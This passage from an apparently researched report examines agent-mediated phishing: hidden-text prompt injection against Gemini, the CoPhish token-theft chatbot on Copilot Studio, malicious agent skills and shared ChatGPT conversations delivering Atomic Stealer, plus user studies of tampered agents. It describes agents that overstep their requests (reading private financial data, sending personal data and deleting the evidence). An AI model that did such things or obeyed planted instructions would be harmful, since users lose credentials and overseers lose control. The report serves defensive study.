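They also tested whether models would comply, in 5,200 experiments with 13 models and four ways of representing a web page. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. Models complied less often when the page kept its structure. An 8% success rate would be enough for most spammers, who can send a message to a million people. These tests used a mixture of instructions found on the web, many of them harmless, and a criminal who tailored one lure to one popular assistant might succeed more often.

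Neither search covered email, where an attacker can choose the recipient, and Google's archive also leaves out most social media. So far, the public record contains successful demonstrations and real attempts, but no documented case of someone losing a credential to hidden text in this way. Such a theft would be hard to trace, because the victim would remember a warning from Gemini and a phone call, and the email behind the warning would still look harmless when reopened.

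### An attacker's assistant on Microsoft's website

In a CoPhish attack, the attacker builds their own assistant instead of influencing someone else's. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) describes the method, which uses Copilot Studio, a Microsoft service for making chatbots without much programming. Microsoft hosts a demonstration page for each chatbot on its own domain. The page looks much like Microsoft's Copilot, though an attentive visitor might notice the small icon of a different Microsoft product.

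The attacker registers an application with Entra ID, the system through which organisations manage their Microsoft accounts, and chooses which permissions it will request. They then build a chatbot in Copilot Studio and set its "Login" button to lead to that request. Copilot Studio lets builders edit a chatbot's sign-in routine, so the attacker adds a step that sends the result of the sign-in to their own server. Finally, they send the victim a link to the chatbot's demonstration page, such as by email or in a Teams chat.

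The victim opens a page on a Microsoft domain and clicks "Login". Microsoft's genuine consent screen appears, showing the application's name and the permissions it requests, such as reading and sending mail. If the victim accepts, another genuine Microsoft page gives them a numeric code to type into the chat. This is a standard step in Copilot Studio, though it looks odd. The chatbot now holds an access token, a string that lets anyone who has it use the account within the permissions granted. A step the attacker added to the chatbot forwards the token to the attacker, and the victim can go on chatting as usual.

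Microsoft's servers send the token out and the victim's browser never connects to the attacker's server, so a company that monitors its employees' web traffic wouldn't see the token leave. The victim also never gives the attacker a password. Datadog Security Labs later found that Copilot Studio didn't reliably log some changes to a chatbot's settings.

In October 2025, Microsoft's default rules already limited which users this attack could work on. Ordinary employees could not approve an unverified application from outside their organisation, so an attacker targeting them had to register the application from an account they controlled inside it. The application could then request access to mail, chats, calendars and OneNote notebooks, but not to files, which Microsoft had excluded in July. Application administrators, who manage an organisation's applications, were more exposed because they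 could approve any of these permissions for any application, including one registered by an outsider.

These rules apply only to the consent request. The "Login" button can lead to any web address, so an attacker could also use it for ordinary phishing by linking to a copy of a sign-in page and collecting passwords from anyone. The button would be more convincing than the first link in an ordinary phishing attack.

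Microsoft acknowledged the technique, classed it as social engineering and promised to address it, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked*. The label is accurate, since each component works as Microsoft designed it, but Microsoft also decides what strangers may publish on its domain and which permissions employees may grant. It had already announced a stricter default for late October 2025 that would still let ordinary users approve access to OneNote, but not to the other data Datadog listed. The change didn't affect administrators.

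Datadog describes a demonstration of CoPhish with a test user and reports no victims, although SC Media's *Microsoft Copilot Studio agents exploited in new phishing campaign* makes it sound as if criminals were already using it.

Unlike in the Gemini and Copilot attacks, the victim of CoPhish has not used the chatbot before, and trusts it because they believe it is Microsoft's. CoPhish fits the definition of agent-mediated phishing only if "an assistant the user relies on" includes one that the user mistakes for such an assistant.

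### Why a token can be worth more than a password

A stolen password often isn't enough to get into an account. Many organisations also require a code from a phone or a hardware key, and a sign-in from an unfamiliar place may set off an alert. An access token is issued after the victim has completed the sign-in, including any second step, so an attacker who steals the token doesn't have to sign in. Rescana's *CoPhish Attack Exploits Microsoft Copilot Studio to Steal OAuth Tokens* gives this as one reason the attack is dangerous. Datadog's test didn't fully demonstrate it, because the token it printed came from an account that had signed in with only a password, but the principle is well established for OAuth.

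A victim who becomes suspicious will probably change their password, the usual response to phishing, but that doesn't withdraw the permission they gave the application. Someone has to remove the application in the account's settings, where it is listed as something the user approved.

Rescana says the attacker keeps access until the token expires or someone revokes it. That may be only an hour or so, which is how long Microsoft's access tokens normally last. To keep access longer, the attacker needs a refresh token, which an application can exchange for new access tokens. A token also gives less access than a password. One that covers only mail and notes can't open the victim's files or change their security settings.

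An attacker who can read a victim's mail for even an hour can often take over accounts unrelated to Microsoft, because many websites let people reset a password through an emailed link. Permission to send mail lets the attacker write to colleagues from the victim's real address, perhaps with a link to the same chatbot. The risk is much greater if the victim is an administrator, because the token can then include the right to change the organisation's applications.

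### Shared conversations on ChatGPT and Grok

On 5 December 2025 the security company Huntress investigated an alert about Atomic Stealer, the malware that the OpenClaw skills also delivered. It looked for a phishing email or a fake installer and found neither. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* recounts that the victim had searched Google for "Clear disk space on macOS". A ChatGPT conversation and a Grok conversation on that subject appeared near the top of the results. The victim opened the ChatGPT conversation, read the numbered steps, and pasted the recommended command into the Mac's terminal.

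The page was a genuine ChatGPT conversation, which the attacker had shared through ChatGPT's public link feature. It contained the harmful command, along with assurances that the command was safe and wouldn't touch readers' personal data. Huntress attributes the page's position at the top of Google's results to deliberate manipulation of search rankings. Its researchers found the same kind of result for several similar searches, such as how to free up storage on a Mac.

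In this attack, the victim read a ChatGPT conversation that someone else had already had, although Huntress describes the infection as a search followed by "a conversation with ChatGPT". The attack involved no prompt injection, and nobody took over the victim's assistant. If the victim had asked ChatGPT the same question, they would probably have received ordinary advice about emptying the trash and deleting old downloads.

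Huntress doesn't describe the prompts behind the conversation, but the attacker could presumably retry in private until the model produced something usable, and then publish only that. A hidden instruction in an email is harder to get right because it has to work on the recipient's model, usually at the first attempt. Training models to better recognise planted instructions wouldn't stop a shared conversation, because the attacker was the model's user when it was created.

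The command fetched a script that displayed a prompt for the "System Password". The prompt wasn't a real macOS dialog and didn't have Apple's branding. The script verified the password in the background, then used it to run further commands with full control of the computer. As with the OpenClaw skills, the password request came from the malware.

This version of Atomic Stealer went further than the one Trend Micro examined. It restarted after every reboot, and within a second if someone stopped it. It also looked for Ledger Wallet and Trezor Suite, two applications for managing cryptocurrency, and replaced them with imitations. These asked the user to re-enter their recovery phrase, supposedly for security reasons, and sent it to the attacker. Anyone with that phrase can empty the wallet from another computer. The victim could therefore be asked for a credential again days later, without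 a chatbot's involvement, in what looked like an application they had used for years.

Huntress also partly answers the question about warnings in the OpenClaw campaign. The script it describes removed the macOS quarantine mark from the downloaded program, as the scripts behind the skills did. Huntress calls this odd, because a file fetched by this kind of terminal command doesn't get the mark. Gatekeeper therefore probably wouldn't have shown a warning even without the removal.

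Huntress says the incident is not ClickFix, a term it associates with fake CAPTCHAs. But it plainly fits the broader sense of the term, because the victim ran a command presented as a fix for a full disk. The difference is that these readers were already looking for instructions and expected to find a command, whereas a fake CAPTCHA has to interrupt people and persuade them to do something unusual.

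Huntress lists several things the victim had reason to trust, including Google's ranking, the chatgpt.com address and the familiar layout of a chatbot's answer. It didn't interview victims about which of these mattered. It confirmed one infection and didn't estimate how many others there were, but even one confirmed infection is stronger evidence of harm than exists for hidden text or CoPhish.

### The routes compared

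The best place to stop each attack depends on who handles the attacker's text before the user does. A registry can scan a skill, and a mail provider can strip invisible text from a message. Microsoft can take down a chatbot, and OpenAI or xAI, the company behind Grok, can remove a shared conversation. The user's chance of spotting the attack also varies. Someone reading a Gemini summary can't see the instruction that produced the false warning, but a CoPhish victim gets an accurate list of permissions before clicking "Accept".

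| Route | Author of the request | Apparent speaker | Where the user enters the secret | Who could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skill | The skill's publisher | The user's own agent, then macOS | A password box displayed by the malware | The registry, the agent's model, antivirus software |
| Hidden text | The sender of the email or author of the page | The user's own assistant, or its maker's security team | A fake sign-in page, the chat itself or a phone call | The mail provider, the assistant's maker |
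| Attacker's assistant on a vendor's domain (CoPhish) | The person who built the chatbot | Microsoft Copilot | Microsoft's genuine sign-in page, after which the chatbot forwards the token | Microsoft, administrators who monitor consents, a user who reads the permissions |
| Shared conversation | The person who published the conversation | ChatGPT or Grok | A password prompt displayed by the malware | OpenAI or xAI, the search engine, security software on the computer |

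## How often users notice that an assistant is deceiving them

Judging by the few experiments so far, most people who work with a tampered assistant don't notice anything wrong. None of them appears to have had an agent ask its user for a password or key. The closest are a study in which 303 people did realistic tasks with tampered agents and a trial in which chatbots tried to coax personal details out of 502 people.

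### Nine tasks with a tampered agent

Li and colleagues built a website where people completed tasks with the help of an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They recruited participants through Prolific, a site where people take part in research for pay. A short tutorial encouraged participants to concentrate on the task. About 87% of them used language models frequently or every day, and 39% had IT or other technical jobs.

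Each person did three of nine tasks, and the researchers had planted an attack in all of them. Some attacks changed the agent's work in ways the user could see. Hidden text in a job advertisement made the agent write "Universität" in a cover letter, and a poisoned tool description made it add $10 to one taxi company's fare. Other attacks made the agent overrate a job candidate, misjudge a programmer's code, exaggerate a patient's depression score or invent citations for a web search. A secretary agent copied a note about heart surgery into a flight booking. A mail agent sent personal data to an attacker and then deleted the evidence. In the task most like the OpenClaw attacks, the agent recommended a malicious software package with a name similar to a real package's.

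The researchers gave each participant one of three warnings. Some people saw a static disclaimer at the start, like a cookie banner. Others saw a small icon and a reminder beside every answer. The rest got an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious, and they had to acknowledge it before continuing. The study had no group without a warning, but the disclaimer group was close to one because only 24% of its members noticed the disclaimer.

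A questionnaire for each task then asked whether the participant had noticed anything unusual or questionable. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. They counted the attack as identified if the participant could also describe it correctly.

People noticed something 8.6% of the time with the static disclaimer, 20.0% with the persistent reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting alert. They correctly identified the problem less often, 2.7% of the time with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert.

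### What the percentages count

The 8.6% is almost certainly a share of encounters with an attack, although Li and colleagues present it as a share of participants. The 183 people in the disclaimer group each faced three attacks, for a total of 549 encounters, and 47 reports out of 549 is 8.6%. The same calculation reproduces the rates for the other groups and for the technical professionals within them. The counts in this table are reconstructed this way from the published percentages.

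| Warning | People | Encounters | Noticed something | Technical professionals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static disclaimer | 183 | 549 | 47 (8.6%) | 14 of 207 (6.8%) | 33 of 342 (9.6%) |
| Persistent reminder | 60 | 180 | 36 (20.0%) | 16 of 87 (18.4%) | 20 of 93 (21.5%) |
| Interrupting alert | 60 | 180 | 45 (25.0%) | 14 of 63 (22.2%) | 31 of 117 (26.5%) |

Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed something at least once. This per-person rate matters to an employer, who may need only one employee to raise the alarm, but the rate per encounter is a better guide to how a single attack would fare.

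The group sizes are a more serious problem. Li and colleagues report randomly assigning people to three nearly equal groups of 101, 103 and 99, but their results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60, and the published percentages fit those sizes. Random assignment to equal groups would almost never produce such a split, and the researchers don't explain it. If they ran many of the disclaimer sessions in a separate round, for example, the groups may have differed in more than the warning. The gap between 8.6% and 25.0% is too large to be chance, but the warnings may not explain all of it.

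Other features of the study probably made noticing look more common than it was. An answer of "unsure" may not reflect any real suspicion. Nobody did a task with an untampered agent, so we can't tell how often people would call honest output questionable. The sample questionnaire for the cover letter task also tells participants about the manipulation and asks how severe they think it is. Anyone who read that after their first task started the next one knowing that the agent might be manipulated.

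Some of the attacks, however, left the user very little to notice. Someone whose mail agent secretly sent a reply and then deleted it hasn't been careless in the way that someone who types a password into an unfamiliar box has. A request for a credential has to be visible to work, so this study doesn't show that about 91% of people would hand over a password.

### Why people missed the attacks

Li and colleagues identify six patterns of failure from participants' comments. Many people focused on the task and had no attention left for security, which the researchers call task-focused tunnelling. Some checked the agent's first few results and trusted the rest. Some knew about the risks but found the agent too useful to worry about them. Others took security warnings as a sign of a well-made system. Some assumed that an agent that performs well must also be safe, and some grew less careful as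 good experiences accumulated. A teacher who used to think AI output needed double or triple checking said "this was just fine".

The comments make these patterns plausible, but the researchers don't report how many people each one fits. They also describe the patterns as a sequence, in which usefulness leads to less checking and finally to blind acceptance. A single session of about 40 minutes can't show whether people become less careful as an agent keeps doing good work. That would take weeks of observation.

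Three quarters of participants felt sure they could spot problems with AI, but those with high confidence noticed attacks about as often (8.0%) as those with low confidence (8.9%). Participants who had seen AI go wrong before noticed attacks somewhat more often (9.5%) than those who hadn't (5.0%).

Li and colleagues give more weight to two other factors. People who found the agent's output inconsistent with their expectations noticed an attack in 24.3% of cases, compared with 6.9% for everyone else, and people who distrusted the output during the task noticed attacks about as often as the first group. But participants rated consistency and trust in the same questionnaire that asked whether anything seemed odd. Someone who had just spotted "Universität" in an English letter would give the output low ratings, so the ratings may be a result of noticing the attack rather than a cause.

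### Whether experts do worse

Li and colleagues also report an "expert's paradox", in which technical professionals were easier to deceive than other people. They argue that experts judge the quality of what an agent produces and assume the process behind it is sound. This is reasonable, since a programmer might well check that a recommended package works but not ask where the recommendation came from.

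Professionals noticed deception less often than others in all three groups, but only by three to four percentage points, which is weak evidence of a real difference. Even if professionals and others were equally good at noticing, a difference as large as the one in the disclaimer group would arise by chance about one time in five. The overall rates also include programmers comparing taxi fares and reviewing cover letters, tasks where their expertise neither helps nor hinders them.

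The most dramatic result is from the malicious package task, where 0.0% of professionals noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of other users. These percentages would fit 22 professionals and 37 others, which would mean the difference is three people. The researchers also steered the coding tasks towards people with relevant backgrounds, so the other users weren't ordinary laypeople. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed about half as often as people with less education. That result is statistically stronger, but those degrees could be in any field, so they don't show expertise in agents.

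Expertise doesn't seem to be enough protection. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested 21 people with experience in programming and cybersecurity. The researchers tampered with ChatGPT so that it wrote code with security holes, using either the account's saved instructions or a malicious browser extension. Seven of eight participants missed the holes when the saved instructions were used, and ten of 13 missed them when the extension was used. The sample is tiny, and security holes are hard to find even in code that nobody has tampered with. Still, 13 of the 21 said they had rarely or never considered this kind of attack, even after experiencing one.

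A developer might also read code carefully but pay little attention when the agent asks to install something. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), researchers know little about whether developers who review an agent's code closely are equally careful about the actions it asks to perform. Catching a fake prerequisite depends on how carefully they review those actions.

### Warnings that reassured people

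The interrupting alert helped most where people could quickly check the agent's work. The detection rate rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert in the cover letter task, and from 9.8% to 50% in the web search task. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for travel bookings and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes. A user can confirm a strange spelling in a second but has to look up a fare elsewhere.

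Only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15% is three people and the exact rates mean little. The explanation is still sensible and relevant to credential requests. A user who sees an alert about a supposed prerequisite has to find out whether OpenClawCLI exists, which is more like checking a fare than checking a spelling.

Even after the system alerted them to a suspicious result and they acknowledged the alert, people reported noticing nothing unusual in three quarters of encounters. A real product would probably do worse, because it would have to detect the attacks by itself and would sometimes raise false alarms, which teach people to click through alerts.

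Among people who missed the attack, those who had seen the persistent reminder or the interrupting alert were more likely to report that their trust in agents had grown. One IT professional who missed the attack said the alert had made them more aware of threats and "improved my overall sense of safety".

The alert group rated the experience as more pleasant than the other groups did, but the high rating came from people who had missed the attack. They gave it 4.59 out of 5, while those who had noticed gave it 3.96. Li and colleagues take the group's rating as a sign that users see an interruption as a valuable safeguard. The simpler reading is that the alert comforted people who hadn't understood it. For an attacker, that might be better than no warning at all, because the user comes away believing that something is checking the agent's requests.

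Over 90% of participants in the reminder and alert groups who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future, so Li and colleagues propose training people with simulated attacks. However, people often promise to be more cautious at the end of a security study, and nobody followed up to see whether these participants were.

The study's precise rates and its claim about experts are unreliable. It still supports the conclusions that people missed most of the attacks under every kind of warning, that they couldn't judge their own ability to spot them, and that an interruption helped more than a notice at the start. Some of the study's flaws inflate the rate at which people noticed attacks, which makes the first conclusion safer.

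### People who have doubts and comply anyway

People can miss an attack without falling for it, or notice that something is wrong and still do as the assistant suggests. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, recorded both what people did and what they thought. They told 15 participants that a new employer had sent them a laptop and a security chatbot to help set it up. Participants then configured a real Windows system in five tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a chatbot trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or turning off the screen lock.

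Eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. None reported suspecting a deception, but the researchers classed 17 of 28 responses to the bad chatbot as distrustful. One participant said they didn't know whether to believe the password advice, then made a password from the names of a friend and a pet. Another had "little confidence" in the firewall instructions but followed them because they had no experience with firewalls.

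By Li and colleagues' measure, many of these people would have counted as noticing something questionable. Noticing didn't protect them, because they thought the chatbot was incompetent and had no other source of advice. The researchers had cut off the internet and told participants to consult the chatbot, so compliance was probably higher than it would be at home. With only 15 participants, the proportions are rough.

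Participants were better at spotting bad advice when they were familiar with the subject. Most rejected the advice to turn off the screen lock, which they understood, but they were more willing to install several antivirus programs at once, which sounded plausible. "Never tell anyone your password" is very familiar advice, so an outright request for a password might well fail, but there is no equally familiar rule against installing a missing component.

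People also approve actions they didn't request when the assistant describes them honestly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private financial data. In the group that approved or refused every action individually, roughly 40% of the unrequested actions went through. In the group that set its own rules in advance, about 60% went through (148 cases), and in 133 of those cases a participant had approved the action when asked.

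In Yan's study, the agent overreached without any attacker involved, and the prompts described each action in neutral language. Some participants may have liked the extra help. But an attacker who can choose the wording and attach the request to something the user wants would presumably get more approvals than neutral wording does.

### Chatbots built to collect personal details

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, studied whether people would give a chatbot information they could have withheld. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three open models with four sets of instructions. Participants believed they were trying out a chatbot and could talk about anything they liked.

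One set of instructions produced an ordinary chatbot. The direct version asked for personal information at every turn. The user-benefits version was supposed to answer the user's question before asking for anything. The reciprocal version also answered first, then responded with sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and assured the user of confidentiality. A separate language model counted the personal details in each conversation, and its counts agreed well with a human coder's.

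People disclosed far more to the three malicious chatbots than to the ordinary one, which they told almost nothing. This comparison mainly shows that people answer questions, because the ordinary chatbot rarely asked any. Among the malicious chatbots, people disclosed the most to the direct and user-benefits versions, with no significant difference between the two, and less to the reciprocal one. The most common details were age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. People mentioned income and health less often.

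Perceived risk followed a different order. Participants saw the direct and user-benefits chatbots as riskier and thought they asked for too much. They trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the ordinary one and found its questions just as relevant and justified. They were less likely to lie to it. The researchers compared some participants' answers with their Prolific records and confirmed 40 cases of false information. Of these, 33 involved the direct or user-benefits chatbots and four involved the reciprocal one.

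Zhan and colleagues therefore consider the social approach the most effective. It collected less information, but a larger share of it was true. People had little reason to become suspicious because it kept to the user's subject, even though it asked questions about as often as the other two malicious versions. One participant who wanted advice on changing jobs complained that the user-benefits chatbot had asked for their name and age instead of their skills. Another was talking about their siblings when the same kind of chatbot suddenly asked for contact details. Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, although a few people found its stories about others insincere.

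Later work supports the idea that people excuse a question if it seems to serve their purpose. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Power of Words*, built a chatbot that estimated a user's willingness to talk and changed its approach accordingly. In a study with 84 people, it obtained the specific detail it targeted 73.3% of the time. Users often explained its questions as necessary for good advice and rated it as more trustworthy than a chatbot without these tactics.

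### How far this carries to passwords

Unlike with an age or a hobby, people have heard for decades that they mustn't share a password, and the harm from sharing one is obvious. They also rarely do it. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly, and only a few said they shared passwords with them. The survey dates from mid-2024, before many people had agents that needed access to their accounts, and it relies on people admitting to something they know is unwise.

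False answers also matter more in credential theft. A participant who told a chatbot to call them "Mr. T" had protected themselves and could carry on with the conversation. A false password doesn't work, and the malware that Huntress analysed checked whether the password it was given was correct. A user who is suspicious enough to lie has therefore defeated the attack, at least for the moment. For stealing credentials, an approach that avoids suspicion is more useful than one that collects many answers, some of them invented.

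Sympathy is unlikely to play the same role when an installer asks for credentials, since nobody expects an installer to share a touching story. The relevance of the question probably still matters. Zhan and colleagues' participants objected to questions that were unrelated to what they wanted, so their results suggest that users wouldn't raise this objection when asked for a key while connecting an account. The trial didn't test this prediction.

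In their one comparison of chatbots with another way of asking, the researchers showed 50 more participants a form that offered a more personal chat in return for details such as age, gender and income. Only 24% filled in any of it, while 97.5% and 93% of people disclosed something to two of the malicious chatbots. This gap exaggerates the effect of conversation because the form, unlike the chatbots, had a button for continuing without giving any data. The researchers also picked the two most successful chatbots and tested the form separately from the randomised trial.

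### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment would randomly assign people to receive the same credential request from an agent in a chat, in an email or in a system dialog, and record who complies. The credential, the stated reason and, as far as possible, the wording would be identical, because content alone has large effects. In one experiment summarised in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of research on simulated phishing, researchers sent fake emails to 7,225 students. Of those who received a threat about course registration, 37.3% clicked, compared with an average of 13.3% across all versions.

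The study should also control for timing, because an agent's request often arrives in the middle of the user's own task. If users give the agent more passwords, they may trust it more, or they may simply have been expecting a setup step. Half the people in each group should receive the request during a relevant installation and half at an unrelated moment. Another group should get the combination that Trend Micro documented, in which the agent asks only for the installation and a separate box then asks for the password.

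The agent would have to follow a script. A live model might refuse to pass on the request, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in Trend Micro's test, and the experiment would then measure the model's behavior instead of the participant's. Participants should also have used the agent for a few weeks beforehand, because people don't have much trust in an assistant they have just started using.

An experiment on credential phishing must include some genuine requests. Otherwise, a person who refuses everything would look perfectly secure, even though they couldn't set up a mail agent. *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) is a study with 1,024 participants of an assistant that advised people on whether to disclose digital identity documents, not passwords. One group had no assistant, another had an assistant that made no mistakes, and a third saw a few unusual scenarios mixed in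 with normal ones. An experiment on credentials could mix honest and false requests in the same way, with one group receiving only honest ones.

A study's main outcome should be what participants type and whether it is correct. Researchers can ask what participants noticed after the last request, so that the questions don't reveal the attack. They can't ethically collect real passwords, but the software could check the password on the participant's own computer, record only whether it matched and delete it at once. A safer alternative is an account created for the study that holds part of the participant's payment, so that they have something to lose.

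Such an experiment would need more people than most studies so far. If 13% complied with the email and 20% with the agent, researchers would need about 440 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more to separate the effects of timing. An experiment of this size is feasible, since phishing researchers have already run simulations on tens of thousands of employees.

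The results would also show which defences are most worthwhile. If people enter their password in the system dialog no matter who sent them there, protecting the dialog matters more than changing how agents talk. If the agent succeeds more often than the email only during an installation, people are responding to the timing, and criminals could get the same result with a well-timed email. If the agent succeeds more often regardless of timing, trust in the assistant is a weakness, and an employer couldn't use its email phishing tests to predict how staff would respond to an agent.

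## Why users trust a request that comes from an assistant

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people comply with a request from an assistant, but nobody has tested these reasons against one another using a request for a password. Much of the evidence predates agents and comes from studies of simulated cockpits, an airline booking and fake Windows dialogs. More than one explanation can apply to the same user, who may be in the middle of a task, used to password boxes, and right to think that the assistant usually needs what it asks for.

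### The request arrives during the user's own task

According to Li and colleagues, people who have delegated a task stop asking "Is this safe?" and ask "Is this done?" instead.

Users have more to lose by refusing an assistant's request than by deleting a suspicious email, which usually loses them nothing. If they ask for a summary of their mail and won't install the "missing component", they don't get the summary. The request also makes sense to them because it comes while the assistant is working on a task they gave it.

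The direct evidence for this explanation is mostly participants' comments. One person said they hadn't noticed any risk alerts because they were "more focused on solving problems". Everyone in the study had delegated a task, so there was no comparison group that faced the same deception without delegating one.

The study also can't separate the effect of delegating a task from the effect of having one. The Mac user in the Huntress case, who ran a command from a stranger's ChatGPT conversation, had a task but hadn't delegated it. Wanting to finish a task may matter more than having an agent do it.

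### People check less after good results

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little. Psychologists studied it in the 1990s with simulated flying tasks. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some students a computer aid that was usually right, alongside gauges that were always right. These students missed more of the events that the aid failed to report than students who had only the gauges did. Many also followed the aid's wrong instructions when the gauges contradicted them. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had earlier found that people caught fewer of an automated system's failures if it had been consistently reliable than if its reliability varied.

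By this account, three months of accurate mail summaries would make a user less likely to question a strange request in the next summary. A survey Li and colleagues ran before their experiment fits this prediction. The 193 participants who remembered an AI system going wrong rated their trust in AI at 3.65 out of 5, while the other participants rated theirs at 4.30. Those 193 also reported checking AI output more (4.31 against 3.82).

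These are self-reports, and the causation could be reversed, since people who check more find more mistakes. Checking can also be shallow. One participant looked only for simple syntax errors and trusted the AI "to get the logic right".

The comparison with cockpits is imperfect. Skitka's students could have caught the aid's mistakes by looking at the gauges in front of them. An agent's user often has nothing comparable on the screen, so users may skip checking more because of the effort than because of bias. An agent's good record also comes mostly from handling ordinary mail and legitimate skills, so it is a poor guide to how the agent will handle text written by an attacker.

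### People respond to software as if it were a person

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford found that people apply social habits to computers, even though they know computers are machines. In one experiment, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They rated it more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, much as people soften criticism to someone's face. Nass called this line of work "computers are social actors".

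If people are polite to a program that displays a few lines of text, they may also find it awkward to refuse an assistant that has already helped them. Li and colleagues cite the theory as one reason users trust agents, but they didn't test it.

*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes a more recent test in which 22 adults each talked to two identical chatbots about subjects such as their health, work and goals. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named Sam. Participants wrote longer answers to Sam and found the conversation more comforting, although most suspected that both were chatbots.

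But they didn't rate Sam as significantly more trustworthy, and giving longer answers about work is very different from giving away a password. Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* (2026) reports two online studies in which people felt close to a chatbot especially when they didn't know it was one. That closeness may be weaker for people who have installed an agent, because they know what it is.

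In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, the sympathetic chatbot aroused less suspicion than the blunter ones but did not collect more information. A chatbot's warmth may therefore work mainly by keeping users from objecting.

Users may also trust the request because fluent, confident writing makes a source seem credible. For years, clumsy language helped people recognise phishing emails. An agent removes that clue when it restates an attacker's request in the same competent style as the rest of its answer. Meller worries that the confident tone will make people hesitate less before pasting a command.

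Zhan and colleagues have some indirect evidence that writing style matters. Their chatbots seemed to obtain more personal information when run on a larger model, and users' opinions of them hardly changed. Better writing might be the reason, but larger models may also have been better at following the instruction to keep asking. Style can't be the whole explanation. Gemini's false security warning used the attacker's exact words, so if it was more believable than an email, that was because of where it appeared.

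### The belief that machines are safer than people

The "machine heuristic" is a rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. Its best-known test is an experiment in *Machine Heuristic* (Sundar and Kim, 2019) that involved a request for credit card details.

In the study, 160 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, used a chat agent to find and buy a plane ticket. The agent was presented as either a human or a machine. After returning the flight information, it asked for their credit card details. Participants also responded to five statements about interacting with machines, which measured how strongly they believed in the rule of thumb.

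In Sundar and Kim's study, people were more willing to give their card details to a machine agent than to a human one if they strongly believed that machines are more trustworthy with private information. For people without that belief, the type of agent made no difference. Sundar and Kim conclude that seeing a machine agent brings the belief to mind in people who already hold it. In Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, Sundar suggests that people may think machines don't gossip or try to use their data unlawfully. He also warns that whoever runs the machine could exploit this belief for phishing.

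The experiment measured what people said they would do. Penn State says participants "reported their intentions" to provide the card information, although the paper's abstract describes them as more likely to "reveal" it. People also normally give a card number when buying a ticket. Finally, the experiment used a human travel agent as the comparison. For phishing, the important comparison is between an assistant and an email or a website, which are hardly more human than an assistant.

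There doesn't seem to be a direct replication. *Online Privacy Heuristics that Predict Information Disclosure* (Sundar, Kim and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 786 people about several such rules of thumb, but again asked about intentions. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) adds that some people have a negative machine heuristic and think machines can't make nuanced judgments.

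In a newer experiment, however, people said they would be less willing to disclose health information to a chatbot than to a doctor. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 for a doctor in person, 4.23 for a doctor on a computer and 3.85 for a chatbot.

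Alsaad and colleagues conclude that people are less willing to confide in chatbots than in humans, but their results support this only for a doctor seen in person. The comparison between the chatbot and a doctor on a computer is closer to Sundar and Kim's, and that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). Participants also weren't clear about whether they had chatted with a person or a machine. Those in the online doctor group rated their agreement that they had chatted with a machine at 5.12 out of 7, not far below the chatbot group's 5.92.

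The machine heuristic probably affects some people in some settings, but the evidence is too limited to treat it as a main reason why users would give an agent their passwords.

### Habit and the imitated password box

People who often enter their password when prompted may stop asking where the prompt came from. *Spoofing credential dialogs on macOS, Linux and Windows*, from the security blog Embrace The Red, assumes that frequent requests have conditioned users not to question password prompts much. Meller sees a similar habit with setup instructions, which people have learned to follow quickly.

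The most relevant experiment is by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2012), in *Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity*. They paid 504 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to review three online games. The first two games were on real gaming sites. The third site, which the researchers secretly ran, displayed a notice that the game needed extra software (Microsoft's Silverlight on Windows, Apple's QuickTime on Macs). The page then displayed an imitation of the operating system's password window.

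The researchers couldn't ethically collect the passwords or try them out, so the site sent them only the number of characters typed. They later asked each person whether the password was real. If someone said no, the researchers asked whether they could have the text for analysis, which gave people who had lied a reason to admit it.

In total, 142 people typed something, and 95 of them (nearly one in five of all participants) admitted that it was their real password. In a repeat of one of the more successful versions with 199 new participants, 41 (21%) admitted the same.

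| Imitated window | People | Admitted typing their real password |
|---|---|---|
| Windows permission box for installing software | 192 | 57 (30%) |
| General Windows sign-in box | 93 | 17 (18%) |
| Mac password box, after a window describing the software | 101 | 8 (8%) |
| Mac password box alone | 92 | 4 (4%) |

The table leaves out a small Windows group that got slightly different instructions.

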